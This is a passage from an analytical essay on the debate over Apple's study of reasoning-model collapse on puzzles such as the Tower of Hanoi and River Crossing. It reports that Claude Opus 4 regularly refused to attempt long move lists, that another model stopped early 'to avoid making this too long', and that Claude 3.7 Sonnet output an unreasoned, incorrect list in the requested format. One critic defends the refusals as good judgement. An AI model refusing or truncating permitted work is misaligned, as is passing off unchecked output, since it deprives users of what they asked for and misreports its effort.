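The most damaging objection to this argument comes from Kambhampati's own group. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) reject the second premise. They point out that training rewards a correct answer and does nothing to tie the length of the text to the difficulty of the problem.

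To test the link, they trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each a 30 by 30 grid. Each maze came with a log of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had solved it. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and picks the one with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. The log has an entry for every such operation, so its length measures exactly how much searching A* had to do. The model learned to write such a log and then the route.

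On 1,000 new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct route 80 per cent of the time, and its logs were roughly the right length. On mazes from some other generators, the length of its logs was unrelated to the length of the real ones. The team then gave it 100 grids with no walls. It produced a valid route for five, and on some it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. The training mazes had exactly one route between any two cells and an empty grid has a great many, so the empty grids were very unlike the training mazes, even though they look like the easiest case to a person.

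Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of written reasoning reflects how close a problem is to the training data. Their model was much simpler than Claude or R1. It had about 380 million parameters and was trained only on mazes, by imitating search logs, so their extension of the result to large reasoning models is a guess. The experiment does show that a model can write text in the exact format of a search and still fail when the type of maze changes.

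Sceptics therefore cannot cite the shrinking reasoning in Apple's data as evidence that the models reduced their effort if they also accept the view of Kambhampati's group that length measures familiarity. If length measures effort, the written reasoning on a new puzzle should grow with the puzzle's size and then shrink, as it did in Apple's study, whereas if it measures familiarity, length should have little connection to difficulty even at small sizes.

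### Familiar and unfamiliar puzzles

1. General search works from the rules and the goal, so it should not matter much how often a puzzle appears in the training data.
2. In practice it matters a great deal.
3. Stored routines would explain why.
4. So the models' successes probably come from stored routines.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Apple's suggestion that River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web is a conjecture. The maze experiment is much better controlled but used a small model. Kambhampati's group has also tested models on planning problems with the names changed. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus pointed out that models scored zero on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark designed to exclude questions that had leaked into training data. But those problems were hard as well as unfamiliar, and the models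 tested were the ones available in mid-2025.

The first premise is too strong. A searcher needs heuristics and can learn them from experience, so it will also do better on puzzles it has seen before. A chess player who does worse at an unfamiliar variant is still searching. To distinguish stored routines from search with learned heuristics, it is necessary to look at small puzzles, which a searcher can solve without good heuristics.

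If this argument is right, a model with only stored routines should usually fail on a new puzzle, even one small enough for a patient person to solve by trial and error. It should fail in much the same way on an old puzzle in which everything has been renamed but the moves are the same. It should also improve quickly once its training data includes examples of the new puzzle. If models do well on small new puzzles, this argument fails, however they do on larger ones.

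### Where the critics stand after the results of 2026

Marcus has not withdrawn his conclusion. He reprinted it in April 2026 in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, where he said that a Tufts University study "very much vindicates" the Apple paper. The Tufts team compared two kinds of robot controller on a version of the Tower of Hanoi. One was a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements, and the other combined a neural network with a conventional planner. With three blocks, the combined system succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the best pure network 34 per cent. With four blocks, which were new to both, the figures were 78 per cent and zero.

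This is decent evidence that a planner helps a robot plan, but it has little bearing on reasoning models, which are not robot controllers. The network also failed two times in three with only three blocks, so it could not reliably solve even the small puzzles that reasoning models are said to solve before they collapse. Marcus himself notes that the combined system was built for the purpose.

The title of Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, from the same month, refers to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Marcus credited its success to the conventional code around the language model. Leaked source code included a large block of if-then rules with 486 branch points. These rules show that Anthropic did not rely on the model for everything, but they don't establish which part of the system works out how to solve a programming problem.

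Mathematics has been harder for Marcus to reconcile with his view. In *Five quick updates*, he had approvingly quoted a software engineer who called language models "decent solvers of already solved problems". But in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a still-open conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier, and in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was also unsolved, with Anthropic's Claude.

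Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the May result "clearly impressive" but complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many attempts had failed or how far the method would apply to other work. He also printed a long comment by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who observed that the model had produced the result through written reasoning, without the elaborate supporting software that such results usually need. Newport said the model systematically applied and extended existing techniques to look for evidence that the conjecture was false, which sounds a lot like search.

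In October, when OpenAI released more results, Marcus allowed in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or might have no generality at all. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he called the November proof "truly, genuinely amazing". He gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance over several months, to the proof-checking program Lean and to its library of formal mathematics, and compared the result to IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue searched on an enormous scale, but only in chess. Marcus's objection now seems to be mainly that AI's successes are special-purpose, which is a smaller claim than the one he made in June 2025.

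Kambhampati has changed his view less. "We are in wondrous times", he told Quanta Magazine when asked about the Erdős result, and he does not deny that reasoning models work. He attributes part of the progress to ordinary software that guides and checks the models, and part to the fact that programs can check answers in mathematics and programming, which provides endless training examples. He still thinks the models are probably not learning the underlying algorithms most of the time.

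It is becoming hard to say what evidence would refute this position. If the point at which models fail can move outward with every generation, the position is compatible with almost any success. And a system that stitches pieces together, checks the result and tries again is generating and testing, whatever one calls it. To make the position testable, Kambhampati would need to name something that approximate retrieval can't do. Outsiders also can't examine the raw written reasoning of the models that matter most, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer publish it.

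Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong. He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The article gives no measurements to support these claims, though Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments.

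## The case that the collapse comes from the test and from practical limits

Many of Apple's critics accept the study's numbers but think the test was unfair. They argue that long solutions ran into the output limit, that some puzzles had no solution, and that the models had to write out solutions a short program could produce. If they are right, the argument that the collapse shows a lack of general search fails at its second step, which assumes the test was fair. Shojaee and colleagues answered the main objections, some better than others, in an appendix they added in November 2025.

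### A rebuttal written as a joke

The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within a week of the Apple paper. Its listed authors were C. Opus of Anthropic and Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy. C. Opus was Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4, which had written much of the text. The paper attributed the collapse to output limits, impossible puzzles, and automatic scoring that could not distinguish a model that fails from one that declines to write out a long answer.

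Lawsen had meant it as satire. He was surprised when it went viral and, according to the technology news site The Decoder, found the experience "kind of scary". In an essay quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen wrote that he realised he had "messed up" when he learned from a researcher that conferences regularly receive submissions of about this quality.

Opus and Lawsen's paper contains serious errors. It assumes that a model has to output the full list of moves again at every step, so an answer for n disks takes about 5 × (2^n − 1)² tokens. From this they calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 would run out of tokens after seven or eight disks, almost exactly where Apple reported the collapse. But Apple asked for one list in the final answer and one for each candidate solution, so the length grows with the number of moves, not its square. The arithmetic is also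 wrong, because the formula allows at most six disks with 64,000 tokens. R1 solved some puzzles with eight.

The paper also put River Crossing and Blocks World into formal classes of very hard problems. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted in the LessWrong post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) that the paper cited no source for this, and thought the Blocks World classification was plainly wrong.

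*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, a corrected version, allows about ten tokens per move, which puts the ceiling at 12 or 13 disks. It concedes that the collapse comes well before that.

Marcus called the original an "error-ridden joke" and compared it to the Sokal hoax, a nonsense article that a physicist got into a cultural studies journal in 1996. But the original made at least one valid objection. As Kellogg pointed out, Apple had given the models an unsolvable puzzle.

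### Output limits

A move in Apple's format, such as [3, 0, 2], takes about ten tokens. The table shows how many tokens the shortest solution therefore needs.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Full lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

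At eight disks, a model could write out the whole solution 25 times within its output limit, so the limit cannot explain the failures there. At 13 disks and above, the limit guarantees failure, so Apple's original results for those sizes were not evidence about reasoning, and the team was right to drop them.

The revised paper still includes puzzles with 12 disks, which are also doubtful tests. One list of moves fits within the token limit, but the instructions required the models to write out candidate solutions in their reasoning as well as the final answer. Two lists take 81,900 tokens, so a model that followed the instructions could not finish.

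Shojaee and colleagues reply that the collapse begins well below the limit and that the first illegal move comes early in the list. This is a good reply, because a model that had only reached the limit would leave a correct but incomplete list.

In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three Pfizer employees, did nearly the same calculation and drew the opposite conclusion. They assume eight tokens per move, which puts the ceiling at about 13 disks. The models Apple tested failed at seven to nine disks, so the ceiling does not match the sizes at which they failed, as the paper claims it does. The paper rightly adds that a model also needs room for its reasoning, which it estimates from Apple's data at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately complex puzzles, but this only lowers the ceiling to 12 disks.

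A commenter on Chan's post compared Apple's test to a job interview in which the candidate has 15 minutes to copy out *Crime and Punishment* by hand, without a mistake, on five sheets of paper. The comparison is about right for 15 disks, but a solution for eight disks fits easily within the models' output limit.

### Models that decline to write out the moves

A model may cut its answer short even when it has enough room to finish. Opus and Lawsen cite an attempt by a Twitter user, scaling01, to reproduce Apple's results, in which a model working on the Tower of Hanoi wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

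Chan reran the Tower of Hanoi test and saw something similar. From nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand and gave the correct algorithm. It then wrote an incorrect list of moves in the requested format, without reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4, in Anthropic's chatbot app, regularly refused to try. Chan suspects that this reluctance comes from reinforcement learning, in which models mostly practise mathematics problems and programming tasks. A model will probably not do well on a programming task if it works through the algorithm by hand.

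This plausibly explains why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew. Apple's team called the decline a fundamental limit, whereas Chan sees it as good judgement, and Khan and colleagues compare it to a person giving up on a puzzle that would take thousands of moves. It may also explain why Claude sometimes broke a rule earlier with 12 disks than with ten, because a list written without thinking can go wrong anywhere. Apple's filter for badly formatted answers would probably not have removed such lists, since they were in the right format.

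But in Chan's rerun this behaviour began at nine disks, and the models Apple tested were already failing at seven and eight. It also probably doesn't explain the failures on River Crossing, where the whole answer is 11 short lines, or on Checker Jumping with 24 moves. Chan did not rerun Checker Jumping or Blocks World, though he wrote that he would be surprised if they didn't have similar problems.

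Apple's appendix does not address this objection directly. The team's reply about output limits partly covers it, because a model is unlikely to refuse a task for its length when the solution takes only 127 moves. But a model that refuses a task as too long may also be unable to do it, and Apple's data cannot distinguish refusal from inability. One way to tell them apart is to ask for only a few moves at a time.

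### Asking for a few moves at a time

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model, on the Tower of Hanoi in stages. They kept Apple's prompts with minor changes, gave Gemini the current position of the disks and asked for a fixed number of moves, then started the next request from the resulting position. Because no single answer was long, neither the output limit nor a tendency to avoid long lists should have mattered much. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks.

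Gemini still did worse as the number of disks grew, and it failed consistently from about eight disks. As in Apple's study, the average number of tokens per request rose with the number of disks while Gemini could still solve the puzzle, and then fell. Chan's explanation of the shorter reasoning does not fit this result well, because Gemini had to supply only a few moves and so had no list of a thousand to avoid.

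In a second version, two copies of Gemini took turns. Each received the other's latest moves, worked out the current position, and proposed the next few moves. They did worse than the single model and had trouble with as few as four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves, but they moved disks back and forth without reaching the goal, and their token use stayed high. Limited output space and reduced effort don't explain these failures.

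The study is small. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail ten trials in a row about one time in 18, so Gemini could have a modest success rate at eight disks despite the reported "consistent failure". Dividing the task also changes it, because a model that starts from a half-finished position has to work out where it is in the procedure, while a model writing one continuous list does not. One bad move anywhere still spoiled a trial, so we can't tell from the results whether Gemini lost the plan or made a mistake while following it. The experiment does support Apple on the narrower question of answer length, because Gemini still began to have trouble at about eight disks when its answers were short.

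### Puzzles with no solution

In River Crossing, the size of the boat determines how many pairs can cross. According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, n pairs can cross with a boat for k people if and only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. A boat for two can therefore take up to three pairs across, a boat for three up to five, and a boat for four any number.

A boat for four is always enough, because two pairs can row over, one pair can row back, and they can repeat this until everyone is across. Each actor has his own agent beside him the whole time, so nobody can break the rule. A smaller boat cannot carry two pairs at once, and if only whole pairs travelled, the pair that rowed over would have to row straight back. The solver therefore has to split some pairs up and keep track of who is with whom.

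Apple's original test used a three-person boat for all the larger puzzles, which made those with six or more pairs impossible. One commenter on Chan's post questioned this, because the appendix of the June version mentioned a three-person boat only for up to five pairs, so the team might have used a larger one for six or more. Chan agreed that this was possible. Apple's later reply makes it unlikely, since the team wrote that they discovered the need for a four-person boat "upon further experiments".

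In the same reply, Shojaee and colleagues correctly say that their main findings on River Crossing stand, because most of the models already failed at three pairs.

Opus and Lawsen went further and claimed that models had scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but they gave no example of a model doing this. Even if a model had called an unsolvable puzzle impossible, it might have been right by luck. When Khan and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini without tools on solvable versions of River Crossing, such as five pairs with a boat for three, it sometimes concluded after long reasoning that they were "logically impossible".

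Chan also disputes Apple's suggestion that the models failed because River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are scarce on the web. He found plenty of solutions for three pairs and a boat for two, including on Wikipedia, under the names "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals". Models seemed to do much better when he used those names than when the puzzle was about actors and agents. Claude sometimes gave the right answer after its reasoning had failed to find it, which suggests it had memorized the solution.

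Chan calls this the best case he can make for Apple's paper. A solver that works from the rules should do equally well whether the characters are husbands or actors. But Apple's unusual wording also made the test fairer than Apple's own explanation implies. If Claude had recognised the puzzle, it could have recited the answer. It apparently did not, so it had to try to work out the solution, and it did so badly.

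### A hundred pairs in a boat for four

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also repeated the River Crossing test using only solvable puzzles. They varied the boat's capacity from two to four people and the number of pairs from two to 100, and ran each combination ten times. When the boat held two or four, Gemini solved the puzzles with few tokens, however many pairs there were. It used the most tokens and had the lowest success rates when the boat held three and there were four or five pairs, and five pairs was the worse of the two.

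The 100-pair result, which the team presents as a reversal of Apple's findings, is less impressive than it sounds. With a boat that holds four, any number of pairs can cross if two pairs go over and one pair comes back each time. For 100 pairs, this takes 98 round trips and a final crossing, or 197 crossings in all. A model that has found the pattern only has to repeat it with different names.

The result does show that Gemini could write out nearly 200 correct moves in a row. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes only about 60 more, yet Gemini consistently failed it even in small portions, so the number of moves alone can't explain the failure. Each crossing in the shuttle is much like the one before, but the right move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on where all the disks are, unless the solver uses a rule such as the alternating one.

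The two hard cases are more relevant to search. Four pairs with a boat for three can cross in nine trips, but Gemini found this harder than 197 trips with the bigger boat. The solver can't rely on a repeating pattern and has to choose carefully which pairs to split. The critics can take this as evidence that a puzzle's size is a poor measure of its difficulty, as Opus and Lawsen had argued. Sceptics can point out that Gemini had the most trouble where a solver has to search. Both are right, although Gemini also used more tokens on the hard cases, as one would expect if it were searching.

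The team's explanation is that the puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three lies between two easier regions, one with few pairs and one with many. But the second region, as they describe it, consists of puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three, which have no solutions by their own rule.

The results with a boat for two are the most relevant to Apple's study, because Apple's models collapsed on the puzzle with three pairs and that boat. Gemini had little trouble with the same puzzle on nearly the same prompts. Since at least one reasoning model of 2025 did not share the failure, it is harder to call the failure a limit of reasoning models in general. However, Gemini may have remembered the answer rather than searched for it.

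### Programs and tools

Opus and Lawsen also tried a different task, asking several models for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. They report "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, with answers of under 5,000 tokens. They give no counts and admit in a footnote that they ran too few trials for a statistically strong result.

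The result is easy to believe because the program is a standard exercise. The result shows that the models know the procedure, so their failure to write out the moves must have another cause, but it isn't evidence of search.

Apple's researchers compare the ban on programs to a calculus exam done by hand. They also cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. In their view, tools raise a model's scores without improving its reasoning. The exam comparison works well for River Crossing, where the answer is short but hard to find. It works less well for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which is more like an exam with a thousand nearly identical integrals that students fail if they make one mistake. Such an exam would test their concentration more than their grasp of calculus.

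Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could write complex code. Khan and colleagues partly answer this by showing that o4-mini, which failed at River Crossing by hand, solved it with up to five pairs when it could run Python. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, did too. Both typically wrote a breadth-first search, a program that tries every position reachable in one move, then every position reachable in two, and so on until it reaches the goal.

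They then gave both models a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o correctly judged it too large for an exhaustive search, came up with a plausible shortcut, ran it and presented an invalid solution. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but the model simulated it in Python, found that it failed, and switched to moving people in pairs, which works. Khan and colleagues call the difference between failing by hand and succeeding with tools an "agentic gap".

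Their evidence is a few saved chats with no success rates, so it can't show how often either model would succeed. But a single success is enough to show that a model can be poor at carrying out steps itself and still write code that carries them out. That answers Apple's question, at least for code of this size.

The examples also bear on general search. In the smaller puzzles, the computer does the searching, while the model recognizes that the puzzle consists of positions and legal moves and puts the rules into code. This is a large part of what johnswentworth means by retargeting, since the same search program will work for any small puzzle whose rules the model can write down. With 20 pairs, o4-mini did some searching among plans itself. It proposed one, tested it, rejected it and found another.

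A tool can also help without doing the search. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tests whether models can solve logic puzzles either in one go or by making moves on a board, checking them for broken rules and correcting mistakes. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3 per cent of the puzzles in one go and 30 per cent with the board, though the second figure comes from only 30 puzzles. With extended reasoning, the board helped much less, raising the score from 28.6 to 33.3 per cent on 84 puzzles. One explanation is that a model that can reason at length already does much of the checking itself.

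A tool that only reported broken rules would have suited River Crossing, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet misjudged who was allowed to be with whom. The fault would have been in Claude's checking if it had solved the puzzle with this tool, and in its search if it had kept returning to the same positions.

Chan asks why anyone should judge the language model on its own when even ordinary chatbots now have a code interpreter and internet access. Apple's team and Marcus were asking what a network can do unaided, so what it can do with a computer does not refute them. But Apple's researchers also say that tools become valuable when nobody has yet written the code for a problem and the model has to work it out. They should therefore not object to letting a model write code for a newly invented puzzle.

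### If the limit is real

Chan also argues that language models could still be capable of general reasoning even if they could never carry out thousands of steps by hand without error. He says critics tend to overlook the possibilities between learning the general algorithm and blindly matching patterns. People, for example, catch a ball by following a simple rule of thumb, without solving equations of motion. Chan writes that he too would almost certainly make a mistake writing out the 1,023 moves for ten disks, so he would write a script instead.

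In his view, any agent with limited computing power has to rely on heuristics that have worked before. It may begin by memorising single cases, then learn shallow rules, and later learn deeper ones that apply more widely. Heuristics differ in how far they carry over to new problems, and this difference of degree is what matters.

This is a good argument against treating one failure as proof that a model lacks general search. It fits the definition of general search, which allows for heuristics. But if every failure shows only that a bounded agent has reached the limits of its heuristics, no failure can count against the claim that the agent reasons generally.

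Chan avoids this by listing what would persuade him that language models have a fundamental limitation. A critic should have either a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, and should explain how the limitation fits with what the models already do well, such as writing code. They should also give a reason to think the limitation will outlast researchers' attempts to remove it. For example, Chan would take such a claim seriously if models stopped becoming more reliable while still far below human level, or if irrelevant details in a prompt kept distracting them. Either would take several generations of models to establish.

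## Whether models fail to find the solution or fail to carry it out

Suppose a model has the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi but has a 1 per cent chance of making an illegal move at each step. One illegal move fails the whole answer, so with n disks its chance of success is 0.99^(2^n − 1). That is 73 per cent at five disks, 28 per cent at seven, 8 per cent at eight and 0.003 per cent at ten. The model is no worse at any single move with ten disks than with five. Its accuracy still falls sharply as disks are added, because the solution for one more disk contains the previous solution twice, plus one move. Each extra disk therefore squares the chance of success and multiplies the result by 0.99.

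The third step of the argument from the collapse assumes that the models failed because they did not find a solution. But a model that had found one and made mistakes at a low, steady rate while carrying it out would produce much the same graph.

### How much a steady error rate explains

A constant error rate per move explains some of Apple's numbers quite well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles, which implies an error rate of 0.67 per cent per move. At that rate, it would complete a hundred-move solution about 51 per cent of the time, in line with what Shojaee and colleagues found at that length. It would solve nine disks only 3 per cent of the time, and a model with that success rate has a more than 40 per cent chance of failing 25 times in a row.

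A steady error rate explains the results of Claude 3.7 Sonnet less well. The model was almost perfect at five disks but had collapsed by eight. If a steady error rate gave it 95 per cent accuracy over the 31 moves needed for five disks, it should still have 66 per cent over the 255 needed for eight, but its accuracy fell more steeply than that.

A steady error rate also cannot explain a general tendency to fail earlier with 12 disks than with 10. At 1 per cent per move, the first mistake comes at move 100 on average, whatever the size of the puzzle. Isolated cases can still occur by chance. For a randomly chosen pair of answers, one with 12 disks and one with 10, there is about a one in seven chance that the 12-disk answer goes wrong before move 50 and the 10-disk answer gets past move 100 without a mistake.

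River Crossing is the puzzle that occasional slips explain least well. With a 1 per cent error rate per crossing, a model would complete 11 crossings 90 per cent of the time. To succeed only one time in ten, it would have to get nearly one crossing in five wrong, which looks more like trouble with the rule than an occasional slip. Checker Jumping with four checkers a side has a similar problem, since a model with a 1 per cent error rate should complete the 24 moves 79 per cent of the time.

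However, even a short solution can take many steps to find, so poor execution can also spoil the search. The answer here has only 11 crossings, but a solver who tries every load from every position may need up to 924 checks to find it. At one error in a hundred, about nine of those checks would be wrong. Some wrong checks do no harm, but one that rejects a necessary crossing can keep the solver from finding the solution.

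### Errors that build up

Raju and Netrapalli offer a more detailed account of how a model could do well up to a certain length and then fail quickly. Their account is based on attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a language model uses to produce the next one. In a task like the Tower of Hanoi, each move depends on only a few earlier tokens. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that the network's trained weights are always slightly off, so some attention goes to tokens that don't matter. The resulting errors add up as the text gets longer. At first they do no harm, because the network has to output one token from a fixed set, and a slightly wrong internal result still produces the right one. When the accumulated error crosses a threshold, the network produces a wrong token.

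To turn this into a formula, they treat the largest error in an answer as a vector with q components, where q is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong. Each component is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, and its variance grows with the square of c, the length of the task. The answer is correct if the vector stays shorter than the threshold. The accuracy is then

γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

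where r measures the noise per token, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. In plainer terms, this is the chance that q standard bell-curve numbers, squared and added together, come to less than q/(rc²). Only r and q have to be fitted, separately for each model and prompt.

The variance would grow in proportion to c if the errors were unrelated, and in proportion to c² if they accumulated in the same direction. Raju and Netrapalli found that both versions fit the data about equally well, with the best fit somewhere in between. They prefer c² because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret.

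They tested the formula on three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included the Tower of Hanoi, reversing a list, multiplying numbers and adding them in decimal and binary. They usually sampled 200 answers per model at each length, compared with 25 in Apple's study. The simpler assumption, that every token has the same independent risk of error, did not fit the results well.

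The table compares the two assumptions for the Tower of Hanoi. The last column uses the values of r and q that Raju and Netrapalli fitted to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash is a convenient comparison because its fitted curve and the curve for a steady 1 per cent error rate both cross 50 per cent at 69 moves.

| Moves | Disks that need this many | Steady 1% error per move | Accumulating error (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
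|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 5 | 73% | 99% |
| 63 | 6 | 53% | 59% |
| 127 | 7 | 28% | 12% |
| 255 | 8 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 1,023 | 10 | 0.003% | 0.02% |

Accumulating error produces Claude's pattern of near-perfect results at five disks and near-total failure at eight, which a steady error rate could not reproduce.

### The Tower of Hanoi with the rule supplied

The Tower of Hanoi task always used ten disks, and the model had to write out the first c moves. The disks had shuffled labels instead of running from 1 to 10 by size, so that a model could not recite a memorised list. The prompt gave a complete rule for choosing each move. To find the disk for move n, the model writes n in binary and looks for the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so the last 1 is in the third place from the right and the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk always goes round the pegs in one direction, which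 the prompt also gave.

The models had nothing left to work out, yet their accuracy collapsed as c grew, much as it had in Apple's study. This is the paper's most useful result for this question, and it doesn't depend on the formula being right. Accuracy can collapse just because a model has to carry out a known rule for long enough, so a collapse alone doesn't show that the model failed to find a solution.

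Raju and Netrapalli also argue that the good fit is evidence for their mechanism. This argument is weaker, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many falling curves, and they did not look at attention inside the models. They provide better evidence by using the theory to improve a model's results. If errors come from attention leaking to the wrong digits, then marking each digit with its place should help. They had Flash rewrite a multiplication as a product of polynomials, so that the digit in the thousands place carried the tag x³. By their fitted values, the length at which Flash got half the answers right rose from about eight digits to about 17. With the tags, Flash also did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them.

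One comparison gives the sceptics some support. On the shuffled puzzle, R1's fitted accuracy falls to half at about 37 moves and to roughly 0.2 per cent at 255. On Apple's ordinary puzzle, R1 solved 18.2 per cent at 255 moves without being given a rule. R1 may have partly memorised the standard sequence, which would help less with shuffled labels. But the shuffled version also requires a binary conversion and a label lookup at every move, which creates more chances for error. A run with ordinary labels and the same binary rule would distinguish between these explanations.

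The formula failed completely in one case, ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose and fell erratically as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was switching methods depending on the length, so they wrote a prompt that laid out one procedure for every length and avoided the word "addition". The formula then fitted. This supports part of what Shojaee and colleagues claimed, that models apply what they know inconsistently at different problem sizes. If Claude used one method for ten disks and another for 12, that would explain why it made mistakes earlier with 12, but nobody has shown that it did.

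### What the temperature-zero test ruled out

Some critics blamed the collapse on random sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and normally picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them, and at zero the model always picks the likeliest token. The critics argued that over thousands of tokens, random sampling is bound to pick a bad one eventually.

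Shojaee and colleagues answered by running R1 at temperature zero. It still collapsed on all four puzzles, and on two of them it collapsed at a smaller size. It failed at eight disks instead of nine in the Tower of Hanoi, and at four blocks in Blocks World, a size at which it had solved 44.1 per cent of puzzles with sampling. They concluded that sampling was not the main cause of the collapse.

That is a fair answer to the critics they had in mind, but it doesn't rebut the account in the previous paragraphs. The errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe arise inside the network, before it picks a token. If the accumulated error has already made a wrong token the most likely one, the model will always write that token at temperature zero.

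The evidence that sampling helps is also weaker than it appears. Apple's Tower of Hanoi and Blocks World puzzles each have only one starting layout at a given size. At temperature zero, a model will give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, so 25 runs provide little more information than one. If a model solves 18 per cent of eight-disk puzzles with sampling, it will most likely score either 0 or close to 100 per cent without it, and 0 is the more likely of the two.

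### A million moves, one call at a time

If long solutions fail because errors build up in one long text, the obvious remedy is to break up the text. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call contains the rules, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. Ordinary software passes that position to the next call. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does no long reasoning.

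Separate calls alone would not have been enough. With 99 per cent accuracy per move, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is about one in 10^4577. MAKER therefore asks for each move several times and accepts an answer only when it is k votes ahead of every other. If p is the chance that a single vote is right, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival, the right move wins with probability

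1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At p = 0.99, the odds of a single vote being wrong are 1 to 99. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the odds of a wrong move to 1 to 99³, or about one in a million. With about a million moves, one or so will probably still be wrong, and the chance of finishing without an error is 34 per cent. A lead of four reduces the risk per move to about one in 96 million and raises the chance of finishing without an error to 99 per cent. Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the risk by a factor of 99, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

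GPT-4.1 mini got around one move in a thousand wrong, so a lead of three votes was enough to settle each move. MAKER also discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since those were more often wrong. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

One move needed 18 votes. The disks on one peg ran from 14 at the bottom to 2 at the top, but the model kept reading the list from the wrong end. It took 14 for the top disk and concluded that disk 13 could go on it. The error came from misreading the position rather than from lacking a strategy.

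MAKER's success is not evidence of search, because the model did not have to find the solution, choose between plans or divide up the problem. People put the strategy in every prompt, as a rule that alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only other legal move. They also decided that the unit of work should be a single move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this when they separate execution from what they call insight. But they also mention that models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody gives them one, and they report early experiments in which a version of the system split up multiplication problems for itself. It got all the five-digit multiplications right and 95 per cent of the six-digit ones.

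Before the big run, the team tested several models on single moves and found that the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. So a move in a large puzzle is about as hard as a move in a small one if the model sees it on its own. In the replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro also worked in short stages and still failed at about eight disks, but it had neither a rule in its prompt nor votes to catch its mistakes. Even with an error rate of 1 per cent per move, it would have had only an 8 per cent chance of solving a puzzle of that size, so we can't tell from the replication whether it needed the rule or the votes more.

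### Mistakes that voting cannot correct

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gets a certain move right 40 per cent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The right move wins 23 per cent of the time if the winner must lead by three votes, but less than 2 per cent of the time if it must lead by ten, so collecting more votes makes the result less accurate.

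Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found moves like this in Checker Jumping. They gave models a good strategy and a separate call for each move, as in MAKER, and measured the error rate at every point in the solution. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got no move wrong more than 8 per cent of the time. In Checker Jumping it was almost perfect on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers a side, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Different models had trouble with different moves, which suggests that the errors come from the models rather than from any inherent difficulty in the moves.

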